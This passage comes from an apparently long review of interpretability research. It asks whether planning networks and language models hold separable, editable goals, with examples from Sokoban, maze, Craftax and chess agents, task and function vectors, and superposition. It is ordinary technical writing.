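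The transformer that received the true positions and angles instead of images did well on new goals that involved only free movement, but worse on those that required contact with objects. It succeeded 74% of the time at the training task, inserting a peg into a slot, but 17% of the time at pulling the peg out and moving it elsewhere. Poor vision can't explain that drop. Free movement may be easier because an action has much the same effect everywhere, whereas the effect of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the object.

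These results resemble those of He and colleagues, who found that MuZero's model was least accurate for actions it seldom took. In both cases the planner was separate, but the world model was still shaped by the original goal. However, Nam and colleagues trained each model on recordings of only one task, so their results show the effects of narrow experience and don't establish how much it would help to train on many goals.

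### Training on one goal after another

Developers can also train an agent on several goals in turn without giving it a goal input. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) did this with agents that see an image of an eight-by-eight maze containing a coloured shape. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and 96 more to reach one kind and then another. For a later analysis, they added 190 agents whose training mazes could also contain a distractor. After training, they tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 kinds, and recorded which object it reached first.

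The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training didn't require this consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

Training on a new goal did not erase the old one. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on red crosses did. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

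Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the object reaches a fixed total. As an illustration, suppose the total is 4 and all features change equally fast:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
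| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 2 because it is red, so the values of red and cross each need to rise by only 1. At the end, a red cross is worth 4 and a red diamond is worth 5, so this imaginary agent still prefers its first goal to the one it has just been trained on.

The full model allows some features to change faster than others and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. It uses 57 fitted parameters to predict the preferences of all 298 agents from their training histories. Its average error was 0.151, against 0.204 for a version based only on the last stage of training and 0.368 for a model that assigned equal probability to all outcomes. A version without the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's, so order explained only a small part of the differences between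 agents.

The persistence of old goals is only weak evidence against a goal slot, even though training could have replaced a slot's contents with the new goal. In the main analysis, the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so an agent that still valued the old one lost nothing. The experiment also switched goals only once, whereas Kashtan and Alon found modules in circuits whose goals kept changing. Brown and Young used one network design and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once.

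Their model represents each agent's preferences with just ten numbers. A network could store numbers like these in one place, much as an agent with successor features stores its weights. The same preferences could also come from many separate habits of moving towards certain colours and shapes. We can't tell which is true from the agents' choices alone.

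## Whether learned planners can be pointed at new goals

Some networks have learned to plan without a built-in planner or goal input. Researchers have examined the internals of a few of these networks, so we can see what someone would have to change to retarget the search, as John Wentworth proposed doing.

### How a network plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The best-studied Sokoban networks use a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC network is trained with a model-free method. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, using the same weights each time.

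In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict two things about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. (Either answer could be "never".) Each probe used only the activations for that square. The probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had computed something about its own future moves.

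When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network sometimes abandons a route that turns out to be blocked, or sends a box to a different target. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps. The network also made plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared. In this respect it resembles the map agent.

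*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the procedure in another DRC network. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. The researchers call 59 of them "path channels". A high number in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. Of the other 37, some hold the positions of targets or the agent's next move, and the researchers couldn't interpret the rest.

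The planning has four main steps:

1. The network marks the first few squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen these routes. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. Some kernels continue a route forward from a box, and others continue it backward from a target. The kernels for turning corners have smaller weights, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them.
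3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The kernels carry these back along a blocked route and erase part of it, which gives an alternative route a chance to grow.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, their channels suppress each other and the stronger route survives.

Searching from both ends saves time. If a box is ten squares from its target and routes grow by one square per round, a route from the box alone takes ten rounds to reach the target, but routes from both ends meet after five.

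Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by making the negative numbers near a wall positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through the wall. To test whether the path channels hold the plan, they wiped those channels' memory of earlier steps, so that the network could refill them only from the current board. This cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because wiping a random 37 of the path channels still cut the proportion solved by 41.3%.

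They also overwrote activations to make the agent choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box-movement channels and 53.2% of the time with the agent-movement channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits to the channels that hold only the next move were the most reliable, at 99.7%, but they bypass the plan.

The procedure works on boards larger than the ten-by-ten ones the network trained on. The network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide. In wider levels, the activations faded as the routes got longer. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide. They found similar channels and kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

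These results resolve some doubts about whether training can build a planner. Gradient descent can evidently build one in small steps. In this network, the mechanism for choosing between routes appeared within the first 1% of training. DRC networks are a favourable case because they reuse their weights in every round of search, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without loops.

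### What the Sokoban network values

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels also work somewhat like a value function. Targets add positive numbers to a route, obstacles add negative ones, and the strongest route wins. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that the values it has learned differ slightly from its training reward. (Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call the first finding "sort of a value function".)

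The difference concerns route length. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels don't record how long a route is. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because that one connects first. To show this, the researchers used a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, and filled in most of both in advance. When each route was two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one was missing two, it chose the short one.

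The preference for short routes is a side effect of how fast routes grow, so changing it would mean changing the planning procedure rather than adjusting a number. The attraction of targets is also built in, because it comes from the weights that start routes at targets. The plan-extension kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode which square a box reaches after each push. The network therefore performs the functions of all three parts of a factored agent, but these functions share channels and kernels.

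This makes it debatable whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, which must explicitly represent its objective. The network does search, and the strength of each route is a kind of score. But the criteria for scoring routes are spread across the weights that do the searching.

### Editing a plan, a fact or an objective

Bush and colleagues tested whether they could make their agent carry out a different plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then added the probes' direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for moving along the long route to the activations at its start. At the most effective layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the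 walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of the same size.

In these levels, the boxes still ended up on the targets, so the edit changed how the agent reached its goal but not the goal itself. The researchers also had to repeat the "never" edit at every step, whereas an agent with a new objective should keep making suitable plans without further edits.

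Changing a target's location doesn't change the objective either. If someone edited the channels that mark targets so that the network treated an empty square as a target and pushed a box there, it would still be putting boxes on what it registered as targets. Painting a target on the board would have the same effect. The map agent is different because nothing in the maze marks its goal square. Only its note makes a square the goal, so changing the note changes its objective.

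To show that they had changed the Sokoban network's objective, researchers would have to change what it does when its information about the board is correct. For example, it might still register every target but push the boxes into corners instead. It should also plan competently for the new goal in levels it has never seen. Neither Sokoban study attempted this. *Pacing Outside the Box*, an earlier post about the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, describes modifying such networks' goals as part of a longer-term research agenda. Thomas Bush, who led the other study, has since written in *Searching for Goals* that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible. This is presumably because every level has the same objective, so training never requires the network to represent any other.

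*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network that can connect any two points in a maze but can't do anything else. It works inward from the dead ends, ruling out branches that lead nowhere. The post calls it technically a learned optimizer, but says that the range of goals it can optimize for is very limited.

It can be hard to tell a false belief from an unwanted goal by watching an agent. OpenAI's Minecraft agent VPT killed villagers who were standing under leaves, and *MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) attributes this to the agent mistaking them for tree trunks. If that is right, correcting the agent's perception would stop the attacks without changing its objective. The paper releases 140 instruction-following versions of VPT and tools for studying them, so researchers may soon be able to test such explanations on many agents at once.

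### The maze agent

The distinction also matters for the cheese-seeking network that Mini and colleagues redirected in 2023 by editing a few channels. The researchers tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside its usual top-right area and the route to it branched off from the route to the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, and in others it ignored the cheese and headed for the corner.

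Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the walking distance. They conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings affect which one it pursues.

Editing all 11 cheese-tracking channels worked only slightly better than editing one. The researchers scored each edit by the typical probability of a correct move on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with one channel and 0.695 with all 11. At a score of 0.695, the network would follow a ten-move direct path to the end about 3% of the time.

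These edits changed the network's information about where the cheese was in the maze. Another experiment came closer to changing how strongly cheese attracted the network. The researchers recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector represented the strength of the attraction, adding it should have made the network more likely to go for the cheese, unless the attraction was already at its maximum. The researchers found that subtracting the vector was often equivalent to hiding the cheese, so the vector probably affects what the network perceives.

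A similar vector for the top-right corner had the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. The researchers had calculated it by comparing mazes with different layouts near the corner, so it too may represent a fact about the maze. They could use both vectors together to make the network ignore the cheese and head for the corner, but the network already tended to do that.

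### The Craftax agent

Thomas Bush turned to Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, for a better test of retargeting. Players gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and try to stay alive. The game rewards many achievements, and some depend on others. Making a pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Bush hoped this variety would encourage an agent to develop a general planning ability that could be aimed at different goals.

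*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports results for a transformer agent with about five million weights, trained for a billion steps. Bush trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but no more accurate than probes trained on the raw observation. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations didn't make it pursue other goals.

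Bush takes the first result to mean that the agent doesn't represent these goals explicitly, which goes a little too far. In Craftax, the surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious, so a probe on the observation would do well even if the agent also stored its current goal. The failed edits are better evidence, but they show only that these particular directions don't control the agent.

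Bush then looked for goals in the weights. He trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a single reward, such as one for killing cows, while penalising changes to its weights. He transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. He did this for 12 rewards, including making torches, mining iron and placing stone on lava. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained one.

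These small numbers don't show that Bush had found a goal slot, because the penalty on changes encouraged retraining to alter the agent as little as possible. The pattern of changes also fits a collection of skills better than a single slot. If every goal went into the same slot, retraining should have changed mostly the same weights whatever the reward. Instead, the overlap was larger for goals that require similar skills, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. When Bush transplanted the weights for two goals at once, the agent usually pursued both. A slot that held one goal at a time wouldn't allow this, though a slot that held a strength for each of several goals would.

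Bush thinks the agent has "goal-specific reflexes" that are at least partly retargetable, but no long-range planning that could be aimed at a new goal. On this view, retraining on coal strengthens existing coal-related habits. Bush says the evidence is inconclusive, because the transplanted weights might instead evaluate how useful each action is for a goal.

Each transplant required retraining on the goal in question. All 12 rewards were for things that are useful in the normal game, and the game had already rewarded most of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to give the agent an arbitrary new goal. Bush suggests that this may matter less for agents based on language models, which could have learned about almost any goal from their training text.

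### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network learns to predict which moves the search will favour, so it stores some of the results of planning in its weights. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network also looks ahead when the search is removed.

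They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. A probe could identify the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network. To see whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations for one square at a time with activations from a slightly different position. Replacing those for the square where that later move would land reduced the chance of choosing the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares typically reduced it only to about 37%. (They left out the square of the first move and the one they had altered, which naturally matter.)

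The study followed a single line of play, so it didn't show whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network considers more than one line. Corrupting the squares involved in one of two lines often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the player's own fourth move, though these were weak and depended heavily on the type of position.

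More recent work shows that the network's final output doesn't always match the correct move found in its earlier layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the move that each layer would choose if the later layers did nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles, because a probe could identify the later move up to 79% of the time. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

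Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistakes to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they shifted the activations in one late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit made the network solve 519 it had failed and fail 129 it had solved. The training objective doesn't seem to explain the mistakes, because the search that produces the training targets favoured the correct move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The researchers think the network learned the preference for safe play from ordinary positions, where it is sensible, and wrongly applied it to unusual ones.

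This is a problem for retargeting, because habits in later layers could override the look-ahead even if someone redirected it perfectly. It also suggests that a preference can be easier to edit than a final goal. The researchers made the network less cautious, but it still played to win. None of the three chess studies tried to make the network play for anything else, such as keeping its queen even if that meant losing the game.

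### The four networks compared

The table applies the four grades of separation to each network. It lists objectives separately from plans and facts because a network's plan can be easy to edit even when its objective is not. "Not tested" means not tested in the studies described above.

| Network | Information | Computable from behaviour | Readable from activations | Editable without disturbing the rest | Replaceable with arbitrary contents |
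|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Planned route | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Shown only for other routes to a target |
| Sokoban | Objective | Yes | Not as a separate item | Not tested | Not tested |
| Maze | Location of the cheese | Often | Yes | Nearly | Only for some squares |
| Maze | Attraction to cheese and corner | Partly | Not clearly separate from perception | Partly | Not shown |
| Craftax | Current goal | Often | No better than from the observation | Not with the directions tried | Not shown |
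| Craftax | What it is disposed to pursue | Yes | Not tested | Partly, by transplanting weights | Only for goals used in retraining |
| Chess | Later moves in its line of play | Yes | Yes | Can be disrupted | Not tested |
| Chess | Preference for safe play | Yes | Yes, from each layer's preferred moves | Partly | Not tested |
| Chess | Objective of winning | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

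## Task vectors and function vectors in language models

Language models take on new tasks far more easily than the Sokoban or maze networks do. Given the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, France →", a model continues with "Paris", although the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals. Working out a task from examples is called in-context learning. The model often condenses the task into a single list of numbers, which researchers can insert while the model processes another prompt. This list somewhat resembles the contents of a goal slot.

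Researchers use similar names for three different things:

| Name | What it consists of | How researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| In-context task vector | The activations at one token and one layer while the model reads examples | They overwrite the activations at the same place in a prompt without examples |
| Function vector | The average outputs of a few attention heads, added together | They add it to the activations in a new prompt |
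| Weight task vector | The difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning | They add it to the model's weights or subtract it |

In-context task vectors and function vectors affect only the prompt in which someone inserts them. A weight task vector changes the model itself.

### Copying a task into another prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a procedure that works like this for capitals:

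1. Give the model some examples and a dummy question, such as "Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, Peru →".
2. Record the activations at the last arrow, at a layer partway through the network.
3. Give the model only "France →", and overwrite the activations at that arrow with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the model answers "Paris", then repeat with other countries.

The dummy question keeps information about France out of the vector. Leaving the examples out of the new prompt prevents the later layers from attending to them.

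Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples. Without examples or a vector, they reached only 10–20%. The vector could also override examples of a different task. When the prompt contained examples of changing verbs to the past tense but the researchers inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, LLaMA 7B produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

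Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that carry the task. They studied attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. First they averaged each head's output over many prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompt, as in "Japan → Cairo, Egypt → Tokyo, France →", which makes "Paris" less likely. They replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured the difference:

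effect of a head = P(Paris, with the head's output replaced) − P(Paris, without the replacement)

If the probability rises from 10% to 14%, the head's effect is 4 percentage points. The researchers averaged each head's effects over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest averages, which were 10 of the 448 heads in the model GPT-J. The function vector for capitals is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on prompts about capitals.

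Adding function vectors about a third of the way through GPT-J raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in prompts without examples. In the larger Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. Adding the average of all the activations at a layer instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%, so choosing the right attention heads was important.

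Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued the prompt "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese. With the country-to-capital vector added, it continued with Amsterdam.

The vector doesn't seem to contain the answers. Todd and colleagues found that it had much less effect when they added it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers computations in the layers that follow. They also converted each vector into a ranking of words. The top words for the capital vector were names of capitals, but those for the English-to-French vector were nonsense. They then built new vectors with the same top 100 words as the originals. The new antonym vector was 5% accurate, compared with 48% for the original.

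### When the task code forms

Many researchers had credited in-context learning to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled each kind in turn, sparing any heads that also scored highly as the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads did substantial harm, and the gap grew with model size.

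In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning to copy may help models develop a more abstract representation of the task.

The task can be read from a model's activations through most of a prompt, but the model forms a task code that can direct its behaviour only when it is about to answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 models prompts in which every example had the same "Q:" and "A:" layout. Probes could identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from the activations at almost any of these shared labels and punctuation marks. For most tasks, activations from the last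 colon before an answer made a model perform the task when copied elsewhere, but activations from the other positions had almost no effect.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested how much a vector's effect depends on what the model can already do. Nadaf made vectors for 12 tasks in six models by taking the average activations on prompts with examples and subtracting the average on prompts without them. The better a model did at a task on its own, the better the vector worked (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). A vector for naming a word's broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", worked 90% of the time in one Gemma model and 9% in one Llama model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

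The vectors that worked were mostly independent of the prompt's wording. In Gemma models, a vector for forming plurals was more than 99% accurate even when the new prompt used different wording.

### Tasks that don't fit in one vector

Some tasks that models can learn from examples don't transfer through a single vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, mixed tasks with their opposites. With capitals, for instance, the prompt might be "France → Paris, Tokyo → Japan, Egypt →". The model has to go from country to capital or from capital to country, depending on the word. The researchers tested several such pairs in Llama 7B:

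| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, opposite direction | Examples, both directions mixed | Vector, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |

With the letters, the vector usually led to the right letter but not reliably to the right case.

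Dong and colleagues explain this by arguing that a task vector acts like a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In the simplified transformers they analyse, one example can produce only a rule of the form

output = u (v · x)

where x is the input and u and v are fixed lists of numbers. Since v · x is a single number, every output is a multiple of u. Suppose the rule has to turn x into y and y back into x. Both are then multiples of u, so y = cx for some number c. Turning y back into x uses the same factor, so x = cy, which means that c² = 1 and y is either x or −x. A rule like this can copy its input or reverse it, but it can't swap two unrelated things.

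The predicted exceptions occurred. The vector was 98% accurate at copying letters and 73% accurate at antonyms, which are roughly reversals of meaning. Real language models are more complicated than this rule, so the proof doesn't show that they must fail at the other tasks, but it predicts which ones will be difficult.

Li and colleagues found two more kinds of failure. The first was in counting tasks, such as saying how many of three words are colours. The models got much better at these with more examples, but vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. The second was in prompts that required a different operation on each of several words. The vector carried only the first operation, and the model formed codes for the later ones as it reached them. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) drew a similar conclusion in *One Task Vector is not Enough*.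 They studied 3,096 varied tasks in Llama 3 8B and found that complex tasks relied on several vectors for different subtasks.

These experiments mostly copied activations from one token at one layer. The model might still represent a complex task separately from its knowledge, but with that representation spread across several tokens or layers.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If task codes are separate parts, it should be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with prompts that contained lists of words. To make a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", they combined three others:

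last capital = first capital + copy last word − copy first word

| Task, applied to the last word | Ten examples | Vector made from examples | Vector made by combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Make plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, the combined vector did better than the examples. At least in that case, GPT-J apparently had separate codes for choosing a word and for transforming it. Combining vectors doesn't always work, though. It failed with French, even though the model could do that task from examples. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) found that simple addition can also approximate the vector for a complex task in models that process images as well as text.

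Weight task vectors allow the same arithmetic on the model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define the vector as

τ = weights after fine-tuning − weights before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the vector's entry for that weight is 0.03. Adding the whole vector to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it from the original model changes the same weight to 0.47 and tends to make the model worse at the task. Researchers usually multiply the vector by a scaling factor, which they choose by testing.

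Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned image-recognition models on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, to produce a task vector for each. A model with two of these vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight added, the best model kept 91.2%. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest model cut accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that addition relies on the vectors being nearly at right angles, so that they interfere little with each other.

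Task vectors are good evidence that tasks can be separate from one another, but they don't show that goals are separate from knowledge. Fine-tuning a model to recognise traffic signs changes what it can do, and subtracting the task vector for that training removes some of the skill. If an agent's goal were separate from its knowledge, we should be able to remove the goal and leave the skill intact.

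In another experiment that comes closer to this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The subtraction seems to have changed a tendency while leaving the model's general knowledge of language mostly intact. But the experiment didn't test whether the model could still recognise a toxic comment.

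### Why a task code is not an objective

In-context task vectors and function vectors are arguably factored representations of tasks. A model knows many facts about France, and a small vector determines which of them it uses. In Anthropic's workspace experiments, replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to four different questions. Replacing a function vector instead changes the question while the subject stays the same. Together, these results suggest that a language model can combine many subjects with many tasks without storing every combination separately. The vectors are also easy to replace, although a new one works well only if the model can already do the task.

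But a task code selects a mapping from inputs to outputs, whereas an objective ranks outcomes. The code for capitals turns "France" into "Paris", but it doesn't make the model try to ensure that the user knows the capital of France. If the user misread the answer, a system with that objective would have a reason to repeat it more clearly or draw a map, which the mapping would not provide.

The maze agent that switches between 100 stored tables is limited in the same way. If a new wall blocks its route, it keeps walking into the wall, whereas the map agent needs only a corrected map to find another route.

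The distinction is less sharp if the mapping is a kind of planning. Suppose a model has learned to turn any maze and goal square into a good next move. A vector that triggers this skill would make the model pursue an outcome, even though it technically selects a mapping. Researchers could test for this by inserting a vector and then blocking the obvious way to succeed. For example, they could insert the vector for naming capitals into a model with access to a search engine, then give it a country it knows nothing about. The model should guess if the vector only selects a mapping, but look up the answer if the vector acts more like an objective. The studies above tested short answers, usually a single word, so they don't show which would happen.

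Another difference is that an agent's objective has to keep influencing it as its circumstances change, whereas Li and colleagues found that the effect of an inserted vector often faded after the first part of an answer. A model could still pursue an objective for a long time by rereading its instructions and forming a new vector at each step. The lasting goal would then be in the text, and each vector would determine only the next step.

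### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues could read the goal's location in GPT-OSS-20B with probes, although single-layer edits didn't change the model's moves. They also tested whether the model would vary its actions to reach the same outcome. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to collect a key first. It succeeded every time. When there was no door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. An agent that works out what it needs to reach the goal would behave this way, and a fixed habit of collecting keys can't explain the difference.

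The key still had some influence when it was useless. In the grids without doors, 75% of the moves that took the agent off the shortest path were towards the key. In another set of grids, two paths to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71% against 76%).

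The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association. If so, the association affects what the agent pursues, along with the prompt. But the agent may instead have wrongly expected to need the key later, which would be a false belief and not a second goal.

Arghal and colleagues also used their probes to reconstruct the grid as the model seemed to represent it, then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on that reconstruction. About 58% of the agent's mistakes would have been good moves there, which suggests that many of its failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since there are only four moves and two of them are often equally good. Overall, the agent's moves matched the best moves slightly less often on the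 reconstructed grid than on the real one (about 83% against 87%).

The probes also detected traces of a plan. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe could predict its next five moves exactly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, probes predicted the next move more accurately (66%, up from 42%) but recovered the map less accurately. As with the task codes, the information the model needs for its next output seems to become easiest to decode just before it acts.

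This agent behaves more as if it had an objective than a model given a function vector for capitals does, because it takes different steps in different grids to reach the same kind of outcome. However, its instructions specify what to reach, and the grid in its prompt marks the goal square. As in Sokoban, moving the goal changes a fact about the board but not the objective, which is to reach whichever square is marked.

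### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A rhyme gives clearer evidence of a model working towards a result it has chosen itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line. Anthropic, which developed the model, says its researchers had expected Claude to write word by word without much forethought.

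The researchers then changed these activations and had Claude write the line again. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes two results. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit", its next choice. When they suppressed the pattern for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar".

The planned word is closer to an objective than a task code is. It specifies how the line should end, and Claude has to find words that lead there. In this way it resembles the subgoals in Wentworth's argument for general-purpose search. Suppressing "rabbit" led Claude to use a different rhyme, so the aim of rhyming must have survived the edit. That aim came from the request for a couplet, and the experiment doesn't show where the model stores whatever makes it respond to such requests.

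## Superposition and entanglement as evidence against separable goals

Edits like the one that removed "rabbit" from Claude's couplet work best if a concept has its own direction in the network's activations, so that changing it doesn't affect other concepts. But language models seem to represent far more features (properties of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog) than any layer has dimensions. If so, some of the features' directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Superposition alone doesn't show that a network's goals are impossible to separate from its knowledge, but other kinds of entanglement might.

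### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions and has to store three features, A, B and C. It can space them evenly by placing them 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The dot product of A with itself is 1. The dot product of A and B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and every other pair of different directions also gives −0.5. Adding one unit of A therefore raises A's reading by 1 and lowers the readings of B and C by 0.5 each.

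| Features present | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show when overlap does harm. Many networks replace negative numbers with 0, which makes the readings exactly right if only one feature is present. If two are present, each looks half as strong as it is. If all three are present, they cancel out and the layer looks as if it contains none of them.

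These errors are tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If A, B and C each occur independently on 1% of inputs, two or more occur together on only about 0.03% of inputs. That share rises to 50% if each occurs on half of inputs.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) seems to be the first clear demonstration that trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very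 unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

Overlaps can be much smaller in a large layer. With d features in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

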